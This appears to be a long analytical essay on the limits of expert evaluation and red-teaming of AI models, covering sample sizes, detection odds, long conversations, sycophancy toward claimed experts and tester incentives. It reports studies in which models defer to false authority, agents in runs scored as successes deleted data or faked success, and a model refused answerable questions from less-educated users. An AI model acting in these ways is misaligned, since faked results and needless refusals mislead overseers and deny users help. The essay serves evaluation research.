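The formula assumes that every author wrote the same number of questions, but the 12 product specialists wrote almost 12 each and the ten finance specialists wrote about seven each, so the effective number is slightly smaller. Comparisons between models may be affected less than the table suggests. If an author's questions are difficult for every model, all the scores fall together and the differences between them change little. The r for ranking models could then be lower than the r for a single model's score.

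By the same formula, the estimate by Arnal and colleagues that about 100 questions would have been enough to rank the six models depends on having many question authors. They repeatedly drew random questions from the full set, so a typical draw of 100 included questions by most of the 47 authors. At an r of 0.2, 100 questions spread evenly over 47 authors are equivalent to about 82 independent ones. If five authors wrote 20 each, they would be equivalent to only about 21. A company that relied on the estimate but hired only five experts could end up with a far less reliable ranking.

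Recruiting new authors therefore usually raises the effective number more than getting more questions from the same authors. Suppose r is 0.2. If Sovrano had 20 questions from each of its 47 authors, the total would rise from 413 to 940, but the effective number would rise only from about 160 to 196. If it instead had 94 authors and the same 413 questions, the effective number would be 246. With only the original 47 authors, the effective number cannot exceed 235 (47 divided by 0.2), however many questions they write.

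HealthBench is less limited, with 262 physicians and 5,000 conversations. If each physician wrote the scoring criteria for an equal share, about 19 conversations, then at an r of 0.2 the full set would supply as much information as about 1,080 independent conversations. At the other extreme, three clinicians wrote an entire medical red-teaming dataset covering more than 150 subdomains. Their questions may be less alike because they cover so many topics, but at an r of 0.2 they could not supply more information than 15 independent questions, no matter how many the clinicians wrote.

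## What a short session can find

Spreading the work over more experts makes the results more informative, but each expert then usually gives less time. Twenty specialists may well agree to give two hours each when none of them would give a week. Whether they find a failure in two hours depends on how common it is and how easily they recognise it, and some failures take longer than that to appear.

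### How long experts spend

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 works on red teaming. People did the testing in 38 of them, and the rest used automated methods. Human testers had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Of the nine human exercises the paper sorts by length, two lasted less than an hour, four took hours or days, and three took weeks.

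The rules of an exercise can further limit what testers find. One exercise limited messages to 30 words, which would rule out a message in which a woman describes her bladder infection and leftover antibiotic before mentioning that she takes warfarin. Another gave no points to entries that took more than a set number of turns, so testers had little reason to look for failures that develop slowly.

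Graders of long documents can spend most of a session reading. Arnal and colleagues report that EuroExec's answers averaged about 7,500 words, so the six answers to one question came to about 45,000 words. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading them would take just over three of the five hours that graders spent on each question. That leaves less than 20 minutes per answer for scoring and ranking.

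GDPval's comparisons took over an hour each on average, and some tasks had up to 17 reference files. An expert with two hours could grade about two EuroExec answers or make one GDPval comparison.

### The chance of catching a failure

Let *p* be the failure rate, *r* the recognition rate and *n* the number of answers that the experts examine. The chance of catching a failure in any one answer is *pr*, so the chance of catching nothing in it is 1 − *pr*. If the answers are independent, the chance of catching nothing in all *n* of them is (1 − *pr*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching the failure at least once is:

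1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ

Suppose 20 experts review two answers each, and 1% of answers contain a particular failure. If the experts recognise every failure they see, they have a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, chance of catching it at least once. The raters of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors. If the experts recognise failures at that rate, the chance falls to about 16%. The table shows how the chance changes with the failure rate.

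| Failure rate | Chance of catching it in 40 answers, perfect recognition | Chance in 40 answers, 44% recognition | Answers needed for a 95% chance, perfect recognition | Answers needed for a 95% chance, 44% recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.5% | 83.5% | 29 | 67 |
| 5% | 87.1% | 58.9% | 59 | 135 |
| 1% | 33.1% | 16.2% | 299 | 680 |
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 2,995 | 6,807 |

At EuroExec's pace, grading 680 answers would take about 570 hours. At ten minutes each, a physician would need about 113 hours for 680 chatbot conversations.

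Even these numbers may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that experts are equally likely to recognise every failure. An average recognition rate of 44% could also mean that every expert recognises the same 44% of the kinds of failure and nobody recognises the rest. In that case, after 680 answers, the experts would almost certainly have caught a failure that occurs in 1% of answers if they could recognise it, but would have no chance otherwise. Their overall chance of catching it would be 44%, rather than the 95% the formula gives. All 12 raters accepted the same biology error, which suggests that a whole panel can be unable to recognise some failures.

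### What finding nothing shows

Now suppose that a panel examines 50 answers and finds no failures. The true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be several per cent. If the panel recognises every failure, the chance of 50 clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That chance is 5% when:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

A system that fails 5.8% of the time would therefore still pass this test one time in twenty. Statisticians call this rate the upper limit at 95% confidence, and dividing 3 by the number of answers approximates it. At that rate, a chatbot that has a million conversations about antibiotics would fail in 58,000 of them.

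The limit rises if either assumption is wrong. With a recognition rate of 44%, it is about 13%. Answers are also often not independent, because questions by the same author resemble each other. If five authors each wrote ten of the questions, and a model's results on questions by the same author had a correlation of 0.2, the 50 answers would carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. The limit would then be roughly 15% with perfect recognition and 35% with a recognition rate of 44%, so a panel that saw no failures could not rule out that the system fails a third of the time.

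### Long conversations

More answers lower the limit, but only for the kind of use the experts tested. If a failure never occurs in the first reply, *p* is zero for everyone who reads only first replies, and they have no chance of catching it however many of them take part.

*When Support Crosses the Line* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined how often failures appear later in a conversation. It tested nine models on 1,058 scenarios in which someone asks for mental health support in Chinese. In each scenario, a good reply has to respect a professional rule. For example, a counsellor should help a client think through a relationship without deciding for them whether to end it. An AI model played the client and kept up the pressure for up to 15 turns. The same AI model judged every reply, and the conversation stopped at the first violation.

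GPT-5.5 broke a rule in its first reply in 7.5% of the scenarios, and at some point in the conversation in 31.0%. An expert who read only the first replies would have missed three quarters of the scenarios in which it broke a rule. In those scenarios, it first broke a rule at turn five or six on average.

This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 gets worse as a conversation goes on, because fifteen replies offer more chances to fail than one. If each reply had carried an independent 7.5% risk, 69% of the conversations would have ended in a violation. The actual figure was less than half that, probably because some scenarios were much harder than others and tended to go wrong early. The simulated client also tried different kinds of pressure and favoured those that worked, so ordinary conversations of the same length would probably go wrong less often.

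*TAF-MED* (2026) found a sharper change over only three messages. In 4,000 conversations with simulated patients who said they intended to treat themselves, models gave unsafe advice in 26.4% of their first replies and 63.0% of their second. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of the conversations. After a safe first reply, the second was unsafe about 80% of the time when the patient then brought up what other people were doing, but 22% when the patient asked about obtaining the drug. A physician could find this failure in a few minutes if she kept talking after a safe first reply.

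EuroExec and GDPval could not have found such failures even with many more hours of expert time, because each model received one prompt and produced one piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that GDPval's prompts supply all the context, whereas in real work it often takes effort to find out what a task involves.

Long conversations do not harm every model. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested three older models on yes-or-no questions in conversations of different lengths. In conversations with misleading material, Qwen2.5 became less accurate and gave fewer "don't know" answers as the conversation grew longer. DeepSeek's accuracy did not change, and it gave more "don't know" answers. Phi-4 became more accurate. A developer cannot assume that a result about long conversations with one model applies to another.

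Some failures appear only across many replies. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes how months of comfort and empathy from a chatbot could gradually make a distressed person depend on it, without any one obvious violation. An expert who grades replies one at a time would have little reason to object to a kind message like "I'll always be here," and would need to read the whole history to see the growing dependence it was part of.

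### Repeated use

Other effects build up over weeks of short conversations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made versions of Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how strongly they sought a personal relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

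After their first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Participants' sadness when conversations ended grew by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

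The rise in sadness was modest and came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. But the engagement ratings clearly show why more short sessions cannot replace longer use. Twenty people having one conversation each would probably have confirmed the 11-point advantage. A single person could have noticed it fade over twenty conversations. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers commonly use to train models, overestimate how much people will like this behaviour in the long run.

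Making each session longer may not help either. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults about their use of chatbots and whether they felt dependent on AI. How dependent they felt was related to how often they used chatbots and how their use had changed over time, but not to the length of a typical session. These findings are self-reported, but they suggest that an evaluator looking for dependence should bring the same people back many times instead of keeping them for an afternoon.

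### Long tasks and delayed consequences

An AI agent, which takes many actions on its own to complete a task, gives experts much more to check than a chatbot does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) follows one 22-minute run of 98 actions. The agent made only two changes to the outside world, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. An expert could watch the whole run in an ordinary session but would still have to notice one wrong recipient among 98 actions.

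Other runs are too long for anyone to read. In Vending-Bench, where agents manage a simulated vending machine business, a single run can exceed 20 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). That is roughly 15 million words, or about 1,000 hours of reading.

Checking only the finished work would save experts time, but they would miss harm done along the way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and classified 6,967 mistakes, nearly three per run. Some runs that scored as successes had deleted data or corrupted systems, and others had faked the success. After a first mistake, agents rarely noticed the error and often failed to recover, while their work continued to look correct.

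Evaluators cannot safely estimate performance on long tasks from performance on short ones either. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete 92% of eight-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. Even that may be too optimistic, because *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell faster with task length than independent errors would predict. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) uses average reliability per step to project that success would drop from 42% at eight steps to 24% at a hundred, but recommends planning for less because failures became more likely as tasks went on.

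Some consequences appear only after the work is finished. A patient who takes certain antibiotics with warfarin may not start bleeding for days, and a grocery chain might need years to learn whether expanding into Italy was a mistake. Experts can still catch these failures in a short session if they already know the danger, as a cardiologist knows about this drug interaction. If nobody yet knows that a piece of advice is harmful, the evaluator has to find out what happened to the people who followed it.

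### Tired experts

Hurried or tired experts can also miss failures in front of them. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists with 10 to 45 years of research experience assessed an AI system that answered questions about scientific papers. Each had written both the papers and the twelve questions, so they should have been excellent judges. They took part unpaid, in two-hour sessions.

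In the first half of the session, the scientists pointed out whatever struck them as wrong. All ten noticed places where the system had misinterpreted a paper, but only one deliberately checked the citations, although the system often invented details in them. In the second half, the scientists worked through a list of 34 questions about particular kinds of error, and eight of the ten found faulty citations.

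A second look at the answers could explain part of this improvement. However, the list helped few scientists find most other kinds of error, including several that nearly everyone had missed the first time, so asking specifically about citations probably made the difference. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists may not have known that AI systems invent citations, and that checking them was too much work for a timed session. The system used a small, outdated model, so its error rate means little for current systems. But the scientists could easily keep trusting citations from a better model, since its mistakes would be rarer.

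The scientists found the list of questions tiring to apply, so a longer list is not necessarily better. The chance of catching a rare failure depends almost entirely on *n* multiplied by *r*. If a list doubles the recognition rate from 44% to 88% but takes so long that the experts review 20 answers instead of 40, their chance of catching a 1% failure stays at about 16%. The list is still worthwhile if it leads them to a kind of failure they would otherwise never notice, such as the invented citations.

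Fatigue could matter even more in EuroExec, where graders had 45,000 words to read for each question. Arnal and colleagues shuffled the answers so that tired graders would not always read the same model's answer last. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but graders can still miss faults in the fifth and sixth answers. Planting the same error in early and late answers would show how much graders' attention declines.

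### Where short sessions work well

A short session is usually enough to find a failure that is common and easy to recognise. If twenty experts each review two answers, they have a 98.5% chance of catching an obvious failure that occurs in 10% of answers, and spending another week to find it again would waste their time.

Experts can also do much better than the formula suggests by choosing what to test. The calculations above treat answers as a random sample, but a physician who suspects a problem with drug interactions would not test at random. Suppose the chatbot omits a needed warning in 1% of all conversations about antibiotics, but in 30% of those in which the patient mentions warfarin in passing. Ten random conversations would give her a 10% chance of seeing the failure. Ten that mention warfarin in passing would give her a 97% chance, and she could hold them all in an hour. If she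 found no failures, though, she would have learned very little about how the chatbot handles other drugs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes testers' ability to adapt to the system in front of them as a key advantage of red teaming. But it warns that the absence of identified risks "does not imply that those risks are low", since testers often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources. The findings can also depend on who the testers are, what instructions they receive and how many rounds they complete.

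Comparing the findings of two separate panels can give a rough idea of how many failures both missed, but not of failures that appear only in longer sessions than theirs. A developer who says that experts found no failures should therefore report how many answers they examined and how long the conversations lasted. If ten cardiologists read 50 first replies and found nothing wrong, up to about 6% of such replies could still be faulty, even if the cardiologists never overlook an error. They also would not have tested how the chatbot behaves ten messages later.

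## Whether models behave differently towards experts

The ten cardiologists might have missed faults that patients encounter even if each conversation had lasted an hour, because a chatbot may treat cardiologists and patients differently.

Suppose a physician is testing a chatbot. If she writes that she thinks an antibiotic is safe with warfarin, and the chatbot agrees because she is the user, it is showing sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. If she writes that the patient's cardiologist has approved the combination, and the chatbot accepts it because a cardiologist supposedly said so, it is showing authority deference, a tendency to give a claim more weight because it appears to come from an expert. She might also offer no opinion but write like a physician, and get a more accurate answer than a patient would.

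If the chatbot gave physicians better answers than it gave patients, testing by physicians would make it look safer for patients than it is. Sycophancy would have the same effect when the physician was right, and when she was wrong, the chatbot would agree with her and make errors she could not see. If the chatbot also deferred to a cardiologist whom the user only mentioned, that would affect any user who mentioned one, including a patient who had misunderstood the cardiologist's advice.

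### Agreeing with the user and trusting a source

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compared how much users and sources influenced models' answers to the same questions. Eight models answered trivia questions in their own words. Some prompts attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". In others, the user claimed to be a domain expert and to be "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. The table shows how much each claim increased the share of wrong answers in five of the models.

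| Model | Wrong answer from a "verified source" (percentage points) | Same answer from a user claiming expertise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The other three models, all open ones, responded more similarly to the two notes.

An expert who tested GPT-5.4 or Grok-4.20 by stating wrong opinions would conclude that they are hard to mislead, but a patient might mislead either model by pasting in a web page that calls a falsehood "verified". Developers have been training models not to give in to users, and this training evidently does not make them equally sceptical of sources.

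The two notes differed in wording as well as speaker, and "verified" sounds more certain than "pretty sure", so Kumar and Chopra ran a further check on three open models. The prompt named the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quoted the same claim. All three models still leaned more towards the wrong answer when it came from the expert source.

The researchers also examined the open models' activations, the lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text. They compared the activations with and without each note to find the pattern that the note added, then removed one pattern at a time. Removing the source pattern from GPT-OSS cut its agreement with wrong sources by 77.5 percentage points, while its agreement with wrong users rose by 8.4 points. Removing the user pattern cut its agreement with wrong users by 16.1 points and with wrong sources by only 9.4.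 The effects were similarly separate in Qwen3.5 but less so in OLMo-3.1, where removing either pattern reduced agreement with users by about the same amount.

In at least some models, then, a developer could fix most of the sycophancy and leave most of the deference to sources in place, so an evaluator who measures only one can't infer the other.

### Whether a higher rank has more influence

If models give more weight to a senior person's word than to a junior person's, the rank a tester mentions will affect what she finds. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They followed each question with a one-line hint, for example that a professor thinks the answer is B. The hint gave no reasons, and only the person's rank changed. The legal ranks ran from an undergraduate law student to a senior legal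 counsel, and the medical ones from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

Without a hint, Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 46% of the law questions correctly, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 54.3% of the questions in one of the two medical sets. The table shows how far accuracy fell when the hint was wrong.

| Rank of the person giving a wrong hint | Gemma 3 12B, law (percentage points) | DeepSeek-R1, medicine (percentage points) |
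|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate law student / first-year medical student | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year law student / third-year medical student | −25.4 | −3.3 |
| Law clerk / chief medical resident | −21.5 | −9.3 |
| Senior legal counsel / board-certified physician | −39.7 | −35.6 |

Wrong hints lowered accuracy more with each step up in the source's rank, except for the law clerk. A physician's correct hint raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 38.1 points, so deference helps when the expert is right.

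Not every model followed this pattern, and the method suited some of them poorly. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to each answer letter, instead of letting it work through the question. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which is built to reason at length before answering, scored 25.7% on the same medical questions, about the same as guessing among four options. Qwen-2.5-14B became more accurate on the mathematics questions even when the hints were wrong. Such results are weak evidence of how a capable model treats an expert.

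*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), which shares two authors with the previous study, used the same four medical ranks with three small open models. It considered only questions that a model had answered correctly without a hint. When a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B got 15% of these questions right, Qwen3-8B 29% and Gemma-2-9B 34%. The same wrong answer from a first-year student had almost no effect.

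One question asked what the urine of a young man with type 1 diabetes would contain after he had gone three days without insulin. Gemma-2-9B correctly worked out that he had diabetic ketoacidosis and that his bicarbonate would be low. It then chose the option that a physician had supposedly endorsed, in which bicarbonate was high. An expert who read the reasoning would notice the contradiction, but would miss the error if they saw only the final answer and shared the physician's mistake.

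In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5.4, to find out whether a model gives in because it was unsure to begin with. They put each question to a model 50 or 100 times to see how consistently it answered. Then they let it choose among four options, suggested a fifth that was always wrong, and asked whether it would switch.

On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched its answer 13.9% of the time when its earlier answers had all been the same, and 29.9% of the time when they had varied. In economics, the figures were 5.5% and 21.9%. Senior experts are likely to ask harder questions than ordinary users. If models are less certain about those questions, they will give in to experts more often than to most users.

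Guo and colleagues also varied how they introduced the wrong option. Models were generally more likely to switch to it when an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had suggested it than when the user presented it as their own belief. In Mistral and Qwen, authority increased switching even when the model had been completely consistent. In GPT-5.4, it mainly strengthened the effect of uncertainty. The physician and the economists were third parties, so the experiment measured deference to authority, although the researchers describe the switching as a response to the user's perceived expertise. It doesn't show what GPT-5.4 would do if the user were the economist.

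### Why one experiment found almost no effect

An earlier experiment found that users' claimed expertise had little effect on how often models agreed with them. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, each preceded by a user's wrong opinion. The models agreed with the opinion 63.7% of the time on average. In some prompts the user also claimed beginner, intermediate or advanced expertise, but these labels never changed a model's rate of agreement by more than 4.4 percentage points. In the two models that the researchers examined internally, the activations for the three levels largely overlapped.

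The choice of models cannot fully explain the conflict, because both this experiment and the one by Joswin and colleagues included Llama-3.1-8B. The model barely distinguished a beginner from an expert in one experiment, but followed a physician far more than a student in the other.

Alternatively, models may respond to rank only when someone other than the user holds the opinion. Wang, Li and colleagues also tested this, by changing "I believe" to "they believe". The models agreed with the third person less often than with the user, by 13.6% on average. Most of the models Kumar and Chopra tested did the opposite and followed a third party more than the user. But their third party was a "verified source", while Wang, Li and colleagues used an unnamed person with a description such as "a researcher in quantum computing". A claim of verification may matter more than whether the prompt uses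 "I" or "they".

Wang, Li and colleagues also put the opinion before the question, while the experiments that found a strong effect of rank put it afterwards. Joswin and colleagues point out this difference and think their order is a better test of whether an expert can overturn what a model has already worked out. The descriptions of rank differed too. "Board-certified physician" and "first-year medical student" are familiar terms that contain a lot of information about a person's training, whereas "a capable in econometrics", one of the labels in the other experiment, is ungrammatical. To settle the question, researchers would have to give the same models the same questions and change the order, the speaker and the description of rank one at a time.

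Newer studies suggest that a user's own rank can matter, at least in medicine. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) compared users who claimed different roles. In multi-turn conversations, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 2.62 times as high for physicians as for laypeople, 2.19 times as high for medical students and 1.23 times as high for nurses. If laypeople got a sycophantic answer 20% of the time, physicians would get one about 40% of the time, students 35% and nurses 24%. These differences evidently don't reflect clinical experience, since most nurses have more of it than a student. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that most models resisted an ordinary user's wrong suggestion, but some became much less accurate when the suggestion came from an expert. The drop was pronounced in versions of Qwen-3 that reason before answering, which often used their reasoning to justify the expert's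 mistake.

The question may matter most. In *Why LLMs Give In*, the odds of sycophancy were about 16 times the average for a question that tended to produce it, and 5.6 times the average for a model that tended towards it. The effect of the question could also explain why Gemini-3.1-Pro's results differ so much between two tests. In Kumar and Chopra's trivia test, a "verified source" overturned only 0.6% of its correct answers. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a test of misleading medical information, overturned 65.0% with a single false claim. The claims in *MedMisBench* were much more specific than a bare statement that the answer is B. Many invented a clinical rule, a threshold or an exception, which gives a model a reason to change its answer.

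Larger and newer models seem more resistant, though not immune, to false claims attributed to experts. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested models with false claims attributed to a clinical authority named in a patient's record. Small models generally failed more often as the pressure rose, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave in only occasionally.

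### Users who seem less educated

Even experts who state no opinion could miss failures if models give more accurate answers to people who seem educated. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this with 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 school science questions. It compared models' answers when a short biography of the user came before each question with their answers when there was no biography.

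On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate for users described as less educated. On the science questions, only Claude showed a clear drop for these users overall. Accuracy fell most for users described as both less educated and non-native English speakers. Claude refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when given no user biography. In one refusal, it told the user that the terminology was "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It answered the same kind of question correctly for other users, so it was refusing questions it could answer.

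A professor testing Claude 3 Opus would probably never have received that reply. But few people give a chatbot their biography, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their AI-generated biographies were caricatures that may have exaggerated the effect. All three models are also long out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current ones.

The closest recent evidence is about fluency in English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help into about 191,000 versions that varied in fluency. Across 34 open models, answers to the least fluent versions were substantially worse than answers to the most fluent. The models mirrored users' weak vocabulary and organisation, but not their spelling mistakes. A senior lawyer who writes polished prompts may therefore get better drafts than many of her clients would.

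This does not show that the models would get more facts wrong for less fluent users. In the triage tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, a patient's use of everyday language did little to reduce accuracy.

### Patients who insist

Patients also want things from a chatbot that a testing physician does not. Someone with a migraine may be convinced that they need a brain scan, and may keep asking for one after the chatbot explains why it is unnecessary. A physician testing the chatbot would probably accept a correct explanation and move on to the next case.

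*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to play patients who kept asking for a CT scan for a low-risk headache, antibiotics for viral sinusitis or opioids for recent back pain. None of them needed what they asked for. Nineteen models, including the one that played the patients, played the doctor, with instructions to be empathetic and follow the relevant medical guidelines. In each conversation of ten exchanges, the patient used one of five tactics, such as expressing fear, citing supposed research or insisting that a previous doctor always agreed.

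Across 1,425 conversations, the models agreed to 44.0% of the requests for scans, 37.9% of those for antibiotics and 27.2% of those for opioids. Results ranged from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini, which refused every request, to Mistral Medium 3.1, which agreed to all of them. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids and antibiotics but agreed to 52% of those for scans. A tester who tried only opioids, perhaps because they seemed the most dangerous, would have found no failures in GPT-5.

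The choice of tactic made little difference. Success rates ranged only from 35.1% to 39.3%, so a physician would need to keep applying pressure but could use any of the tactics. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cited the evidence against a scan but had ordered one by the third exchange.

Three AI models decided whether the simulated doctor had given in, and two physicians who checked 95 of the conversations agreed almost perfectly with those verdicts. But the physicians were better at noticing evasion. One judged that the model had avoided the request in 5.3% of the conversations and the other in 10.5%, while the AI panel's majority vote never found any evasion. The models all date from October 2025 or earlier. The simulated patient was also more stubborn than most real patients, because its instructions forbade it from accepting a refusal.

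Persistence seems to matter a great deal. MedMisBench gave models each false claim in a single message. Claims from a patient overturned correct answers 18.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for claims in the form of a guideline or discharge note and 65.2% for the same kinds of claim with no source. The gap therefore arose mainly because models discounted what patients believed, since an official source added little to a bare statement. A physician who briefly pretended to be a patient with a wrong idea would probably see the model correct her, but she might not discover that it gives in to a patient who keeps arguing.

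Emergency physicians often deal with difficult patients, so they could write excellent tests that imitate them. But someone would have to ask the physicians to act like these patients instead of like a colleague.

### How agreement hides errors from an expert

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 10% of them wrong when nobody states an opinion. An expert tests it and gives her view with each question. She is right 95% of the time, and the model adopts her view in half the cases where they differ. Assume also that her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer.

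| | Expert keeps her view to herself | Expert states her view |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 950 questions where she is right | 95 | 47.5 |
| Errors on the 50 questions where she is wrong | 5 | 27.5 |
| All errors | 100 | 75 |
| Share of errors she notices | 95% | 63% |

On the 950 questions where the expert is right, she notices every error the model makes because its answer differs from hers. Stating her view reduces these errors from 95 to about 48. On the 50 questions where she is wrong, the model would be right 45 times if she said nothing, but when she states her view, it copies her mistake in about 22 of those cases. She doesn't notice these new errors because the answers match what she believes.

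Deferring to a good expert helps her because the model makes fewer errors overall, but it makes her results a misleading guide to how the model will treat other people. She sees errors in less than 5% of the answers, while a patient with no opinion to offer would get wrong answers 10% of the time.

The size of the problem depends on how often the model adopts her view when they disagree. If it did so a tenth of the time, she would still see about 86 of the 95 errors, and the model would copy only four or five of her mistakes. If it did so 80% of the time, she would see only 19 of the errors, and she would also miss 36 new ones that the model had copied from her. The studies of claimed expertise include models near both extremes. They also suggest that the rate varies by question, so a model might keep its own answer on a drug dose but adopt hers on a diagnosis.

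The expert can avoid both effects by keeping her opinion to herself until the model has answered. In EuroExec and GDPval, experts largely did this, because the models received fixed questions and the graders read the answers later. The risk is greatest in red teaming and other live conversations, where an expert naturally says what she thinks or reveals it through a question such as "This is safe with warfarin, isn't it?"

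### Real experts

Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers wrote a rank into a prompt, and few studies have observed real senior experts using these systems. Real experts may influence models less than the experiments suggest, because they seldom state their rank when they ask a question. They may also influence models more, because they make better arguments. For example, a real senior lawyer would cite a statute, while the "senior legal counsel" in *Who Endorsed It?* only named an answer.

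Researchers often pick the planted wrong answer at random, whereas an experienced physician's mistakes are usually plausible. Guo and colleagues found that models gave in more often when the suggested answer was plausible. Experiments with random wrong answers might therefore underestimate how many of the expert's mistakes the model in the example would copy.

A model might also defer to experts without being told their rank. Mammen and colleagues compared a model's activations for answers written in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, with no mention of who had written them. They then used the difference to make the model less inclined to follow experts' wrong hints, which suggests that models process an expert's style and an expert's title in related ways. If style alone can produce deference, a cardiologist could not avoid it by leaving out her job title, because her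 choice of words would still reveal her expertise.

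## What payment and selection for difficulty encourage

A tester's incentives can also affect what she finds. Suppose a physician has agreed to test a chatbot for three hours and notices in the first ten minutes that it left out a warning about warfarin. How she spends the rest of the session probably depends on how the evaluator rewards her.

If she is paid by the hour, she can take the time to consult a reference work and try other drugs. But she earns the same whether or not she finds anything, so she has little reason to persist with a tedious search. Payment per test question rewards speed. At $50 a question, she would earn $50 an hour by writing one careful question an hour, or $150 by writing one every 20 minutes. The quickest way to write more questions is to reuse the warfarin case with a different patient and another antibiotic, but such similar questions add little information.

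A prize for every failure would give an expert testing a chatbot a strong reason to look for more failures, but also to report doubtful ones. She would gain nothing by reporting that the chatbot had handled 30 other drugs correctly, which the evaluator would need to know to estimate a failure rate. If she works unpaid for a place on the list of authors, she may care a great deal about the subject but stop as soon as she has done enough to qualify. If her reward is early access to an unreleased model, she may spend the session learning what it can do for her own research. She may also hesitate to annoy the company, since it decides whom to invite next time.

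These predictions are plausible, but the effects have not been measured. To measure them, an evaluator would have to randomly assign similar experts to different rewards, give them all the same system with the same planted faults, and compare their reports. Comparing existing evaluations would not isolate the effect of rewards. EuroExec's experts received a stipend and the testers at DEF CON were volunteers, but the tasks and models also differed.

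### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a prominent example of paying experts to stump AI models. It has 2,500 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with short answers that are easy to check. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected them from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize fund of $500,000. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. But a question had to stump several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, before its writer could submit it.

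*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper in Nature, reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and that about 13,000 questions stumped the models. The prize fund averages about $38 for each of those 13,000 questions, which a physician could earn in 15 minutes at the rates Mercor advertises. The money alone would therefore attract few senior physicians, unless they were confident of writing one of the best questions. Co-authorship may have mattered more to them.

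Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the 13,000 questions, but they did not have to verify an author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. Even one five-minute check per question would have taken about 1,080 hours.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, found some of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam puzzling and had experts in biology and chemistry examine them. Published research directly contradicted the official answer or the reasoning behind it in 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, according to FutureHouse's results as quoted in the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025).

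One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and does not appear in published lists of the Earth's noble gases. Another question was how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded that this limit applies to vials and that staff should use an ampoule immediately.

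Contributors had to write questions that the models got wrong, but reviewers did not have to confirm that the answers were right. FutureHouse thinks this incentive led to trick questions that confused even the people who wrote them.

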